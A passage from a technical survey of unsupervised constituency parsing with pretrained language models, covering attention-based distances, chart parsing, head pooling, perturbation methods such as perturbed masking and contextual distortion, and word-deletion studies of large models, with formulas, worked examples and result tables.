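Attention distributions gave the best result for seven of the eight models. Kim and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain much information besides phrase structure, which obscures the relevant differences. That is plausible, but the comparison was also uneven. A base model has 312 settings based on attention and only 36 based on hidden states, and the best of 312 will tend to beat the best of 36 even if neither kind is better on average.

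To check whether the chosen settings were just lucky, Kim and colleagues tested them on MNLI, a collection of sentences for testing inference, whose trees come from an automatic parser. The best Penn setting for XLNet-base scored 39.2 there, and no other setting for that model scored above 39.3. A setting that works on newspaper text therefore seems to work on other English too, although right-branching trees score 51.9 on MNLI, well above every model.

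Kim and colleagues noticed that the highest-scoring models, XLNet and GPT-2, were both trained with autoregressive prediction or a variant of it. They wondered whether this kind of training makes a model more sensitive to syntax, but thought it was too early to say. Later methods reversed part of this ranking.

### Scoring whole spans

Splitting at the largest distance is greedy because the procedure chooses each split without considering how it affects the rest of the tree. It also relies on very little evidence, since each distance involves only the two words on either side of a gap. If the distance between "they" and "watched" were 0.35 instead of 0.50, the first split would fall after "film", "they watched a film" would become a unit, and no later step could restore the verb phrase. This single change would lower F1 from 0.857 to 0.571.

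Kim and Lee (2020), in *Multilingual Zero-shot Constituency Parsing*, an early version of their multilingual paper with Bowen Li, replaced the greedy procedure with chart parsing. Their method gives every span a cost and looks for the tree with the lowest total. A single word costs nothing. For a longer span from word $i$ to word $j$,

$$s_{\text{span}}(i,j) = s_{\text{comp}}(i,j) + \min_{i \le k < j}\big(s_{\text{span}}(i,k) + s_{\text{span}}(k+1,j)\big)$$

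The first term measures how badly the words of the span fit together. The second is the combined score of the two parts, with the split placed where that score is lowest. The calculation works through the spans in the same order as the inside algorithm, so it covers every possible binary tree.

There are two versions of $s_{\text{comp}}$. The pair score is the average distance between all pairs of words in the span, including words that are not neighbours:

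$$s_p(i,j) = \binom{j-i+1}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i \le x < y \le j} f\big(g(w_x), g(w_y)\big)$$

The characteristic score first averages the attention distributions of the words in the span, which gives a typical distribution $c$, and then measures how far each word is from it:

$$s_c(i,j) = \frac{1}{j-i+1}\sum_{x=i}^{j} f\big(g(w_x), c\big)$$

It needs fewer comparisons, because the number of pairs grows with the square of a span's length.

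To see how the extra comparisons help, take the misleading distance of 0.35 and add invented distances for the other pairs:

| | watched | a | film | this | afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| they | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| watched | | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| a | | | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| film | | | | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| this | | | | | 0.15 |

"They" is fairly close to "watched" but far from every other word. The greedy tree and the correct tree differ in only one span. The greedy tree has "they watched a film", while the correct tree has "watched a film this afternoon". The average distance is 0.338 over the six word pairs in the first span and 0.303 over the ten in the second. The trees share all their other spans, so the correct tree has a lower cost than the greedy one. It also has the lowest cost of all 42 possible trees, so the chart method selects it.

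On the Penn Treebank, the chart method beat greedy splitting in most of the cases Kim and Lee tested, by up to six points for BERT-large. It is slower, especially on long sentences.

### Combining heads and models

A single head may reflect noun phrases well and clauses badly, so it makes sense to combine several. In the later version of the paper, Kim, Li and Lee ranked all of a model's heads by F1 on the development set, parsed the sentence with each of the top $K$ and merged the trees.

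Trees can be merged because a tree can be turned back into distances. In the usual definition, the distance at a gap is the height of the smallest subtree that contains the words on both sides. The correct tree for the example gives (4, 2, 1, 3, 1) for its five gaps. The greedy tree with "they watched a film" as a unit gives (3, 2, 1, 4, 1), and the right-branching tree gives (5, 4, 3, 2, 1). If three heads produce these three trees, the average is (4, 2.7, 1.7, 3, 1). Splitting at the largest values yields the correct tree even though two of the heads were wrong, because their errors were in different places.

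With this kind of merging, the best English model reached 42.9 on Penn using greedy splitting, and XLNet reached 46.4 using the chart method with the pair score. The original result was 40.1, so using more heads contributed nearly as much to the improvement as the better search did.

In *Revisiting the Practical Effectiveness of Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, Kim (2022) selected heads with an algorithm that goes down the ranked list and keeps a head only if adding it raises F1 on the development set, instead of keeping a fixed number. A variant called beam search keeps several promising groups of heads at once and extends each one. The last column of the table shows the results of adding heads one at a time.

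| Model | Greedy splitting, one setting | Chart, top K heads | Chart, heads added one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.4 | 42.7 | 43.0 |
| BERT-large | 34.2 | 44.2 | 45.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 33.8 | 44.9 | 45.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 34.1 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| XLNet-large | 38.1 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| GPT-2 | 37.1 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 39.4 | 38.4 | 38.0 |

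BERT and RoBERTa gained about ten points or more, while GPT-2 gained nothing. GPT-2 looked more sensitive to phrases than BERT in 2020 but less sensitive two years later, although neither model had changed.

The largest improvement came from pooling the heads of 16 models, four of them multilingual. The pool scored 55.3 with heads added one at a time and 55.7 with beam search, while the compound PCFG averages 55.2. The pool's trees recovered about as many noun phrases as the PCFG (74 percent), and more prepositional phrases (75 against 68 percent) and adverb phrases (72 against 52 percent). Pooling helps to find short phrases that individual heads miss, but recall of verb phrases was still 42 percent, far below the 71 percent of right-branching trees.

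Kim repeated the selection with fewer gold trees to test how much the 55.7 depends on the roughly 1,700 in the development set. The two versions scored 49.4 and 51.3 with 17 trees, and 46.2 and 45.4 with a single tree. A supervised parser trained on the same 17 trees scored only 17.0, but with a tenth of the development set it reached 71.4, far above any of the frozen models. Extraction is therefore practical only when no more than a few dozen annotated sentences are available.

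The method is also slow. The pool of models took 27 minutes to parse the Penn test set. Kim avoided this delay by training an ordinary parser on the extracted trees, as if they were gold annotations. The new parser took 32 seconds and scored 59.3, better than the trees it was trained on. Presumably many of the errors in those trees were too irregular for it to learn.

### Reading the weights directly

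All the methods so far ask whether two words have similar attention distributions. Zeng and Xiong (2022), in *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models*, asked how much attention words give each other. Their first parser, UPOA, splits a span where the attention between the two parts is weakest. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$, the distance between a left part running from $x$ to $y$ and a right part running from $y+1$ to $z$ is

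$$d = -\frac{\sum_{i=x}^{y}\sum_{j=y+1}^{z} \left(a_{ij} + a_{ji}\right)}{2\,(y-x+1)(z-y)}$$

UPOA scores a split as minus the average attention weight between the two parts, in both directions. To score a split of "watched a film this afternoon" after "film", it averages twelve weights, because each of the three words before the split can attend to each of the two after it, and vice versa. UPOA therefore depends less than the original method on the two words beside the gap, though it also works greedily from the top down.

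The second parser, UPIO, scores each span by how much its words attend to one another compared with the rest of the sentence. The inside association of a span is the average weight among its own words, counting the weight each word gives itself. The outside association is the average weight between those words and all the others, again in both directions:

$$s_{\text{in}}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j \in [x,y]} a_{ij}}{m^2}, \qquad s_{\text{out}}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in [x,y],\; j \notin [x,y]} \left(a_{ij} + a_{ji}\right)}{2m(n-m)}$$

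Here $m$ is the length of the span and $n$ is the length of the sentence. A good constituent has a high $s_{\text{in}} - s_{\text{out}}$, and UPIO uses a chart to find the tree with the highest sum of this difference over its spans.

Subwords need slightly different treatment here because a split word both gives and receives attention. Zeng and Xiong summed the attention weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them, so that each word's weights still sum to one.

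On the frozen BERT-base model, UPOA scored 50.9 on Penn and UPIO 50.4. Zeng and Xiong compare these scores with 42.3 for the method of Kim and colleagues with the right-branching bias. Without the bias, the same model scored 32.4, more than 18 points below UPOA. Recall rose from 31 to 79 percent for prepositional phrases and from 42 to 66 percent for noun phrases, but only from 28 to 33 percent for verb phrases.

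UPOA and UPIO used the three heads that did best on the development set, in layers 4, 7 and 9. When Zeng and Xiong averaged all 144 heads instead, the scores fell to 39.6 and 39.2, about the level of right-branching trees. A single gold tree was enough to choose heads that kept the score above 49, so the good heads are evidently easy to identify.

In their other tests, they gave BERT some further training on plain newspaper text and scored the trees by corpus F1. Removing the outside association lowered UPIO from 50.3 to 41.1, which suggests that weak links to the surrounding words mark a phrase as much as strong links within it do. Replacing the greedy search with a chart lowered UPOA from 50.9 to 22.4, roughly the level of random trees. Zeng and Xiong explain that the outside association of smaller spans has no bearing on where to split a larger one.

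The chart searches more thoroughly, but it fails because it minimizes the wrong quantity. Every pair of words has to be separated somewhere in the tree. Separating "a" from "film" at the bottom adds their full weight to the total, whereas separating them near the top adds little, because the average there covers many other pairs. Minimizing the total therefore favors trees that separate closely linked words near the top.

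BERT-base has scored 32.4, 42.7 and 50.9 with the same parameters, so a low score from one formula is weak evidence that a model lacks information about phrases. The highest score so far is better evidence, but it is only a lower limit on how much of this information the model contains.

### Why causal attention causes trouble

In a GPT-type model, a causal mask lets each word attend only to itself and earlier words, so the attention of "a" cannot reflect the noun phrase it opens. The mask also affects the distances in ways unrelated to phrases.

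Imagine a head that has learned nothing and spreads its weight evenly over the available words. The first word gives all its weight to itself, the second gives half to each of two words, and so on. The Hellinger distance between word $i$ and the next is then

$$d_i = \sqrt{1-\sqrt{\frac{i}{i+1}}}$$

For the five gaps in a six-word sentence, this gives distances of 0.54, 0.43, 0.37, 0.32 and 0.30. The distances fall from left to right, so the tree is right-branching. The chart method with the pair score gives the same tree for this sentence. On Penn, such a head would score 39.4 without any information about English, which is higher than the best GPT-2 setting and equal to the best GPT-2 medium setting.

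On Penn, the GPT-2 scores do not appear to be an artefact of the mask. If they were, the trees should find most verb phrases and few noun phrases, as right-branching trees do, but they do the opposite. On MNLI, however, the best setting for GPT-2 medium, a head in layer 3, finds 61 percent of verb phrases and only 32 percent of noun phrases, close to the right-branching profile of 75 and 28 percent. Its score of 49.1, the highest of the eight models on MNLI, may come more from the mask than from syntax.

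The mask has the opposite effect on UPOA. One of the two directions in the formula is always zero, which only halves every distance. But late words spread their weight over more words, so each of their links is weaker. With the same evenly spread head, the weakest link is always the one to the last word, so UPOA splits off the last word at every step and produces the left-branching tree, which scores below 9 on Penn. UPIO has a related problem. Early words spread their weight over fewer words, so spans at the start of the sentence look more tightly bound than they are. Zeng and Xiong tested only BERT, so nobody knows how far real heads in GPT-type models would overcome these effects.

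Heads in such models often put most of their weight on the first token, whatever the sentence. All words then have nearly the same attention distribution, and the small remaining differences determine the tree. Chart parsing gives such a head a very good score. Li, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* that a head that gives every word the same distribution has the lowest possible cost, since any group of words appears perfectly uniform. To rank heads without gold trees, they changed the cost to also account for how much neighbouring spans differ.

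Heads of this sort would explain a pattern in Kim's results. Compared with using the best single head, merging the trees of all the heads in the best layer changed the scores of BERT and RoBERTa by at most two points. But GPT-2 fell from 34.5 to 26.4, GPT-2 medium from 38.0 to 28.2, and CTRL, a larger autoregressive model from 2019, from 35.7 to 28.7. With carefully selected heads, CTRL reached 45.8, slightly more than BERT-large. Causal attention can therefore still give a reasonable result, but it leaves fewer useful heads, so choosing them matters more.

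### Newer models

No published study appears to have applied these attention formulas to a decoder-only (GPT-type) model from 2024 to 2026 and scored the resulting trees on the Penn Treebank. The experiment would be feasible for models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads to search. The attention weights of commercial models are not accessible.

Recent work on syntax in large models mostly uses evidence other than attention. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, used probes to study links between individual words instead of constituents. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024) reconstructed trees for 60 sentences from the words that ChatGPT deleted, using the model's answers rather than its internal states. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-aided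 Unsupervised Constituency Parsing with Multi-MLLM Debating*, had several models that handle both images and text debate how to parse a sentence.

The work most closely related to the methods above is *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It linked each token to the earlier token whose hidden state was nearest in L2 distance. The links form a tree that connects individual tokens and has no nodes for phrases. Sakajo and colleagues then measured what proportion of the tree's connected pieces consist of adjacent tokens. This proportion rises up to about the middle layers and then declines, and it is lower when the input is in random order. In training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, small pieces of this kind appeared earlier than large ones.

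The peak in the middle layers resembles what Kim and colleagues found in much smaller models. But a piece made of adjacent tokens need not be a constituent, and "film this" would count as readily as "a film".

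## Finding constituents by changing the sentence

Constituency tests distinguish "a film" from "film this" by changing the sentence around them. Several extraction methods do the same with a language model, hiding or moving some of the words and measuring how much this changes the numbers the model computes for the others. *Unsupervised Parsing by Searching for Frequent Word Sequences* describes such parsers as looking for the spans most independent of the rest of the sentence. Cao, Kitaev and Klein trained a classifier to judge whether the changed sentence is grammatical, but the methods below involve no further training.

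### Masking two words at a time

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measured how much each word in a sentence affects BERT's prediction of each other word. To find the effect of "film" on "a" in "they watched a film this afternoon", they would first replace "a" with BERT's mask symbol and record the hidden state at that position, which reflects what the rest of the sentence suggests about the missing word. They would then mask "film" as well, run BERT again and record the hidden state at the same position. The distance between the two is the impact of "film" on "a":

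$$f(x_i, x_j) = \big\lVert H(\mathbf{x} \setminus \{x_i\})_i - H(\mathbf{x} \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i \big\rVert$$

Here $H(\cdot)_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, and the set after the backslash lists the masked words. Both runs mask word $i$ because its hidden state would otherwise mostly reflect the word itself. If a word has several subwords, all are masked together. Wu and colleagues also measured the drop in the probability of the correct word, but straight-line distance worked better in their tests on links between individual words.

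Repeating this for every pair of words fills an impact matrix. In a sentence containing "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", "media" and "on" are both next to "transitions", but "media" had far more impact on it. An automatic parser's tree for the sentence also puts "media" closer to "transitions" than "on" is.

To turn the matrix into a tree, Wu and colleagues look for the split with high average impact within each part and low average impact between the parts. If $\bar F(A,B)$ is the average impact on the words of $A$ from the words of $B$, a split into a left part $L$ and a right part $R$ scores

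$$\bar F(L,L) + \bar F(R,R) - \bar F(L,R) - \bar F(R,L)$$

The procedure takes the highest-scoring split and repeats the search inside each part. The following matrix for "the critics watched films" uses invented numbers. Each row shows how much the other words affect one word.

| | the | critics | watched | films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| critics | 4 | | 3 | 1 |
| watched | 1 | 3 | | 5 |
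| films | 1 | 2 | 5 | |

Splitting after "critics" gives an average of (6 + 4)/2 = 5 within the left part and also 5 within the right part. The four numbers at the top right average 1.5 and the four at the bottom left average 1.75, so the split scores 5 + 5 − 1.5 − 1.75 = 6.75. A single word has no impact on itself, so a one-word part counts as zero here. Splitting after "the" scores −1.5, and splitting after "watched" scores −2. The best tree is therefore ((the critics) (watched films)).

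On the Penn test set, BERT-base scored 42.1 with a version of this method that favours right-branching trees and 41.2 without that bias. Right-branching trees scored 39.8. Wu and colleagues added the bias for a fair comparison with earlier parsers that had the same one. The table shows F1 and the share of gold phrases found.

| Trees | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases | Subordinate clauses |
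|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking | 42.1 | 45% | 47% | 51% | 52% |
| Right-branching | 39.8 | 25% | 72% | 42% | 69% |

The overall scores are close, but the methods find different phrases. Perturbed masking found 52 percent of subordinate clauses, while the Ordered Neurons model found 15 percent despite its higher overall score of 49.4.

Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*, doubted that the lead over right-branching trees meant much. They scored the extracted trees against right-branching trees instead of gold trees and got 56.1, so the extracted trees resemble the baseline more than they resemble the annotation. That comparison somewhat overstates the likeness because the trees came from the version with the rightward bias, and because two binary trees can agree completely, while no binary parser can score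 above 84.3 against Penn's flat trees.

Niu and colleagues also replaced BERT's vectors with random ones. The score fell to 29.7, still about ten points above random trees, so part of the score comes from the splitting procedure. When they used distances computed from the gold trees instead, the score was only 50.1, even though those distances are enough to reconstruct a binary tree exactly. The procedure evidently loses a good deal of information, and BERT may not account for much of the gap between 42.1 and the ceiling.

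Finally, Niu and colleagues tested the method's premise. If impact reflects constituency, neighbouring words that are farther apart in the gold tree should have less impact on each other, so tree distance and impact should have a strong negative correlation. They found a weak positive correlation, averaging 0.20 to 0.26 per sentence on the Penn test set. This suggests that impact between neighbours is a poor guide to phrase boundaries, though the parser might still work because it averages over blocks of words.

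Wu and colleagues accepted that the trees were only slightly closer to linguists' trees than simple baselines were, and described the score as a lower bound on BERT's parsing ability. They also used the matrix to build dependency trees, which link individual words. *What Does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024) found that such structures differ from a standard dependency annotation in ways that have no counterpart in linguistic theory.

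### Swaps that break phrases

Testing whether BERT's hidden states are sensitive to phrase boundaries does not require building trees. Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, rearranged the words of Penn Treebank sentences and measured how much the hidden states changed. They returned each word's hidden state to its original position before comparing, so that the measure would reflect a change in context and not merely a change in order.

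In one experiment, swapping two phrases from a sentence's gold tree distorted BERT's hidden states less than swapping two non-phrases of the same lengths, even for words that had not moved. In another, swapping two neighbouring words caused more distortion when the swap crossed a phrase boundary. In the running example, swapping "film" and "this" crosses the boundary between two noun phrases, while swapping "a" and "film" stays within one. The distortion also grew with the distance between the two words in the tree, and this relation became stronger in later layers.

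Alleman and colleagues still found the difference when they compared word pairs with similar rates of co-occurrence. Without this control, the result might have reflected only that words in the same phrase often occur together in ordinary text. They found the same broad pattern in RoBERTa, XLNet and two smaller models related to BERT. Untrained versions of the models reacted equally to every kind of swap, so the difference comes from training.

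These experiments used gold trees to decide what to swap, so they don't provide a parser. They do support the assumption that a change disturbs the model less when it respects phrase boundaries, which a parser needs if it finds constituents by changing the sentence. One difficulty is that swapping verb phrases distorted the hidden states more than swapping noun phrases did. In the intermediate layers, this difference persisted after Alleman and colleagues accounted for the greater length of verb phrases.

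### Testing whole spans

Li and Lu (2023) built a parser on that assumption in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency*. Their method tests every span of the sentence, using changes modelled on three of the linguists' tests, whereas perturbed masking compares pairs of words. In the table, ▢ stands for a mask.

| Change | Applied to "a film" | Applied to "film this" | Words compared with the original |
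|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | they watched ▢ this afternoon | they watched a ▢ afternoon | Those outside the span |
| Decontextualization | ▢ a film ▢ | ▢ film this ▢ | Those inside the span |
| Movement to the front | a film, they watched, this afternoon | film this, they watched a, afternoon | All |
| Movement to the end | they watched, this afternoon, a film | they watched a, afternoon, film this | All |

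Substitution imitates replacing a phrase with a pronoun. A single mask replaces the whole span, and BERT can treat it as any word that fits. Decontextualization imitates the test of whether a phrase can stand alone as an answer. In sentences with moved parts, commas separate the parts.

Li and Lu never ask whether the changed sentence is grammatical. They compare the hidden states of the same words before and after the change. If $\mathbf{H}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{H}}$ hold the hidden states of $T$ words in the two versions, the distortion is

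$$d(\mathbf{H}, \tilde{\mathbf{H}}) = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{H} - \tilde{\mathbf{H}} \rVert^2}{T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mathbf{h}_t - \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t \rVert^2$$

or the average squared distance that a word's hidden state has moved. Substitution and decontextualization produce one such number each. Each movement produces three, because Li and Lu measure the span, the words before it and the words after it separately. The cost of a span is the average of all eight numbers, or of six if the span stands at the beginning or end of the sentence and so has other words on only one side.

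Spans of different lengths need an adjustment before a parser can compare them. A change to a long span tends to disturb less information, so a long span usually has low distortion whether or not it is a constituent. Without a correction, almost any long span would look better than a good short one. Li and Lu therefore divide each span's distortion by the combined size of all distortions for spans of the same length in that sentence:

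$$\hat d(i,j) = \frac{d(i,j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{j'-i' = j-i} d(i',j')^2}}$$

Suppose the five two-word spans of the example have distortions of 6, 6, 2, 8 and 2, with the 2s belonging to "a film" and "this afternoon". The square root of the sum of their squares is 12. Dividing by 12 gives "a film" a cost of 0.17 and "film this", which has a distortion of 8, a cost of 0.67. Suppose also that the two five-word spans have distortions of 1.6 for "they watched a film this" and 1.2 for "watched a film this afternoon", both lower than the 2 for "a film". The square root of the sum of their squares is 2, so their costs are 0.8 and 0.6. The nonsensical "they watched a film this" now has a higher cost than "a film", and the verb phrase "watched a film this afternoon" still has a lower cost than the other five-word span.

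The best tree has the lowest total adjusted distortion $\hat d(i,j)$ over its spans. Chart parsing finds it as in Kim and Lee's method, with $\hat d(i,j)$ in place of their attention-based score $s_{\text{comp}}(i,j)$.

The adjustment also favours balanced trees. A six-word sentence has five two-word spans but only two five-word spans, and scaling each group to the same overall size makes the costs in the smaller group larger. If all spans of the same length had equal distortion, a two-word span would cost 0.45 and a five-word span 0.71. The right-branching tree would then cost 2.23, while a tree that divides the sentence into two groups of three words would cost 1.89. Movement instead favours spans at the edges of the sentence, because a span already at the end stays where it is when "moved" there, and only a comma is added. Li and Lu did not report results for an untrained model, which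 would have shown what these built-in preferences contribute.

### Scores and phrase types

Li and Lu applied the method to four frozen models, choosing the best layer for each on the development set.

| Model | Layer | F1 | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases | Adverb phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10 of 12 | 49.0 | 65% | 39% | 74% | 64% | 49% |
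| BERT-large | 15 of 24 | 48.2 | 62% | 42% | 69% | 64% | 50% |
| RoBERTa-base | 11 of 12 | 46.7 | 58% | 41% | 63% | 58% | 52% |
| RoBERTa-large | 21 of 24 | 48.8 | 61% | 43% | 71% | 59% | 55% |
| Right-branching trees | | 39.8 | 25% | 72% | 42% | 38% | 69% |

Perturbed masking reaches 41.3 to 42.9 on the same models, 4.5 to 7.5 points below contextual distortion. Contextual distortion also beats Kim's best results from merging the attention heads of a single model, by 1.3 to 6 points. Zeng and Xiong's UPOA had already reached 50.9 with frozen BERT-base by using attention weights directly, but Li and Lu omit it from their comparison and describe their own scores as the best for frozen masked models.

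UPOA and contextual distortion have similar recall by phrase type on the same BERT model, high for noun and prepositional phrases and low for verb phrases. UPOA uses attention weights from a single run, while contextual distortion changes the sentence and compares hidden states. Because the methods differ this much, their similar results suggest that the pattern is partly due to BERT and not only to either formula.

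The low recall for verb phrases is a serious weakness. BERT-base finds 39 percent of them, against 72 percent for right-branching trees. Li and Lu attribute the success with noun, prepositional and adverb phrases to meanings that depend little on context. Verb phrases depend on it more. Moving "watched a film this afternoon" to the front separates the verb from its subject, and masking the whole phrase leaves only "they" to compare. Alleman and colleagues found that verb-phrase swaps cause more distortion, which fits this explanation. The adjustment for length may add to the problem, since it penalizes long spans more and verb phrases are often long.

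Fairly late layers work best. Li and Lu suggest that later layers contain more information about meaning, which their changes disturb. In BERT-large, however, performance drops in the last layers, and they suspect that the model was not trained for long enough. On the test set, gold constituents usually had lower distortion than other spans of the same length, as the method requires.

### What each change contributes

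To see which changes matter, Li and Lu removed them one at a time.

| Model | All three | Without substitution | Without decontextualization | Without movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 49.0 | 47.2 | 44.2 | 40.9 |
| BERT-large | 48.2 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 45.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 46.7 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 41.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 48.8 | 46.9 | 46.8 | 40.2 |

Removing any of the three changes lowers the score. Movement matters most in three models, while decontextualization matters most in BERT-large. Movement's importance does not seem to come only from its weight in the average, where it typically supplies six of the eight numbers. When Li and Lu adjusted the three changes separately and then added them with equal weight, the scores for three models stayed within a point of the originals, though RoBERTa-large's fell by two and a half points.

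Movement alone scores between 39.1 and 45.9, decontextualization between 32.5 and 39.7, and substitution between 25.4 and 31.0, well below right-branching trees. Movement is the best single change for every model except BERT-large, where decontextualization scores slightly higher. Combining the three changes helps most with noun phrases. With BERT-base, no single change finds more than half of them, but the three together find 65 percent.

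Li and Lu add a span's scores from the different changes. F1 fell to between 37.0 and 43.1 when they instead used only the lowest score, which treats passing one test as enough, or only the highest, which treats failing one test as decisive. Adding the scores allows strong evidence from one change to outweigh weak evidence from another.

### Labelling the constituents

The trees from both methods have no labels. *Unsupervised Full Constituency Parsing with Neighboring Distribution Divergence* (Peng, Li and Zhao, 2021) uses substitution to find constituents and label them. It relies on the idea that a noun phrase can usually replace another noun phrase without making the sentence odd, while a verb phrase cannot.

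They start with a small set of "molds", which are sentences containing one phrase whose label is known. To test a span from a new sentence, they put it in place of the known phrase and measure how BERT's predictions for the surrounding words change. They mask each surrounding word in turn, before and after the replacement, and compare the two probability distributions. Because synonyms should not matter, they first add up the probabilities of all words with the same part of speech. If $q_k$ and $q'_k$ are the resulting distributions at position $k$, the divergence is the average over the set $U$ of unchanged words:

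$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{k \in U} \sum_{c} q'_k(c) \log \frac{q'_k(c)}{q_k(c)}$$

where $c$ runs over the parts of speech. In "The spider built its nest in the cave", changing "built" to "made" gives a divergence of 0.69. Putting "a wasted bridge" in place of "built its nest" gives 6.42, because a noun phrase now stands where a verb phrase belongs. Peng and colleagues also make the reverse replacement, with the known phrase inserted into the new sentence, and add the two results. A low total means that the span probably has the mold's label.

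One configuration scored 61.8 for unlabelled spans on the Penn test set, and a stricter one scored 55.4 when the labels also had to be right. These results required more human help than the others. Peng and colleagues built fewer than 25 molds, mostly from the first 50 annotated sentences of the development set, and wrote grammatical rules about which parts of speech can begin, end or surround each type of phrase. The rules alone scored 32.5, so the divergence adds a great deal.

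Peng and colleagues' score of 61.8 is also hard to compare with the 49.0 of contextual distortion. They list a right-branching baseline of 16.5, which comes from DIORA's scoring procedure, alongside scores that other researchers obtained with the standard procedure. Their parser also does not have to build binary trees, so the ceiling of 84.3 does not apply to it. It has the familiar weakness with verb phrases, recalling 39 percent of them compared with 66 percent of noun phrases, which Peng and colleagues explain by the greater variety of verb phrases.

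### Cost and settings

Changing the sentence takes much more computation than reading attention, because the model must run once for each changed sentence, while a single run yields every attention distribution. The table gives approximate numbers for a 20-word sentence and a base model.

| Method | Runs of the model | Settings to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention or hidden-state distance | 1 | 348 |
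| Perturbed masking | 210 | 12 |
| Contextual distortion | 750 | 12 |

For a 20-word sentence, perturbed masking needs 20 runs with one word masked and 190 with two. Contextual distortion needs four runs for each of the 189 spans of two to 19 words. A graphics processor can handle many of these runs at once, but Li and Lu estimate an hour for the 1,700 sentences of the development set with BERT-base, or about two seconds per sentence. Kim's pool of 16 models took about two-thirds of a second per sentence, although the hardware may have differed.

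In return, both methods have only the layer to select, so their best setting is much less likely to have scored well by luck than the best of the 348 settings that Kim and colleagues had for a base model. This count leaves out choices made while designing the method. For example, Li and Lu squared the distances after squaring did better in preliminary experiments on Penn. Without it, the four models score between 0.4 and 1.7 points lower.

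### From masked to autoregressive models

The methods depend on masked models because autoregressive models such as GPT-2 have no mask symbol and have never learned to treat a gap as an unknown word. They also process text from left to right, so changing a word cannot affect the hidden state of any earlier word, and half of the impact matrix would always be zero.

Contextual distortion would have a similar problem. Replacing a span at the end of the sentence changes nothing before it, and there is nothing after it to compare. Every span that runs to the last word, such as "film this afternoon", would therefore get a perfect substitution score, and substitution alone would always produce the right-branching tree. Li and Lu name the restriction to masked models as a main limitation. *Towards Transparent AI* (September 2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, still lists perturbed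 masking among techniques for encoder-only models, the family that includes BERT.

Researchers have since studied constituents in autoregressive models through the models' answers, most directly by asking for the tree. *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* (2023) reports an F1 of 76.87 without giving the model any example trees, although the models often produced invalid trees or altered the sentence. The training text of a model that can do this probably included descriptions of syntax, and perhaps bracketed sentences, so the score measures something different from the structure a model learns by predicting ordinary words.

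*Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, a word-deletion study by Liu, Xiang and Ding, is closer to a constituency test because the task never mentions syntax. The prompt describes a man who says "she had" instead of "She had an idea", and asks what he would say for another sentence, such as "We put some orders together". The answer "We put together" deletes the constituent "some orders", while "We put some" deletes "orders together", which is not a constituent.

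Given a single example, ChatGPT deleted constituents far more often than chance, and GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results. When the deleted phrase was a noun phrase inside a verb phrase, a small neural network given word meanings and positions, but not pretrained on sentences, needed about 50 examples to do as well. ChatGPT also favoured deleting constituents in grammatical but meaningless sentences, so plausible meaning cannot fully explain its choices.

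To recover a tree, Liu and colleagues paired each test sentence with many examples, which led the model to delete different strings. They used a chart to find the binary tree that contained as many of the deleted strings as possible. In their illustration, the model deletes "the cat" from "John found the cat" in 53 percent of trials, "found the cat" in 44 percent and "John found" in 3 percent. The tree (John (found (the cat))) accounts for 97 percent of these deletions, and ((John found) (the cat)) for only 56 percent. For real sentences, the best trees accounted for about 80 percent of ChatGPT's deletions and matched the gold trees significantly better than chance.

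The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2025. In a comment on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), one reader objected that constituents also tend to be coherent in meaning and to consist of words that often appear together. A model could delete the most cohesive group of words without representing the whole sentence as a tree. The chart would not show whether the model represents such a tree, because it returns a complete tree for any set of deletions. The same objection applies to contextual distortion, which favors spans whose meaning depends little on the words around them.

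## Hidden help from word order and from gold trees

A parser that never trains on gold trees can still benefit from information about the correct trees. Its designers may build in a preference for right-branching trees, which suit English. They may also use annotated sentences to choose the layer, the attention head or the distance formula. Either kind of help can raise F1 by ten points or more.

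### A splitting rule that leans to the right

The Parsing-Reading-Predict Network and the Ordered Neurons model build their trees with a rule that *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) examines in detail. Each word has a score, and the parser splits a span just before its highest-scoring word, or just after it if that word comes first. When the split falls before the word, the word comes first in the right-hand part and still has the highest score there, so the next split separates it from everything after it.

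In a three-word sentence, the tree is right-branching if the highest score falls on the first or second word, and left-branching if it falls on the third. Random scores therefore give a right-branching tree two-thirds of the time. In longer sentences, random scores are twice as likely to make a constituent of the last few words as of the same number of words at the beginning.

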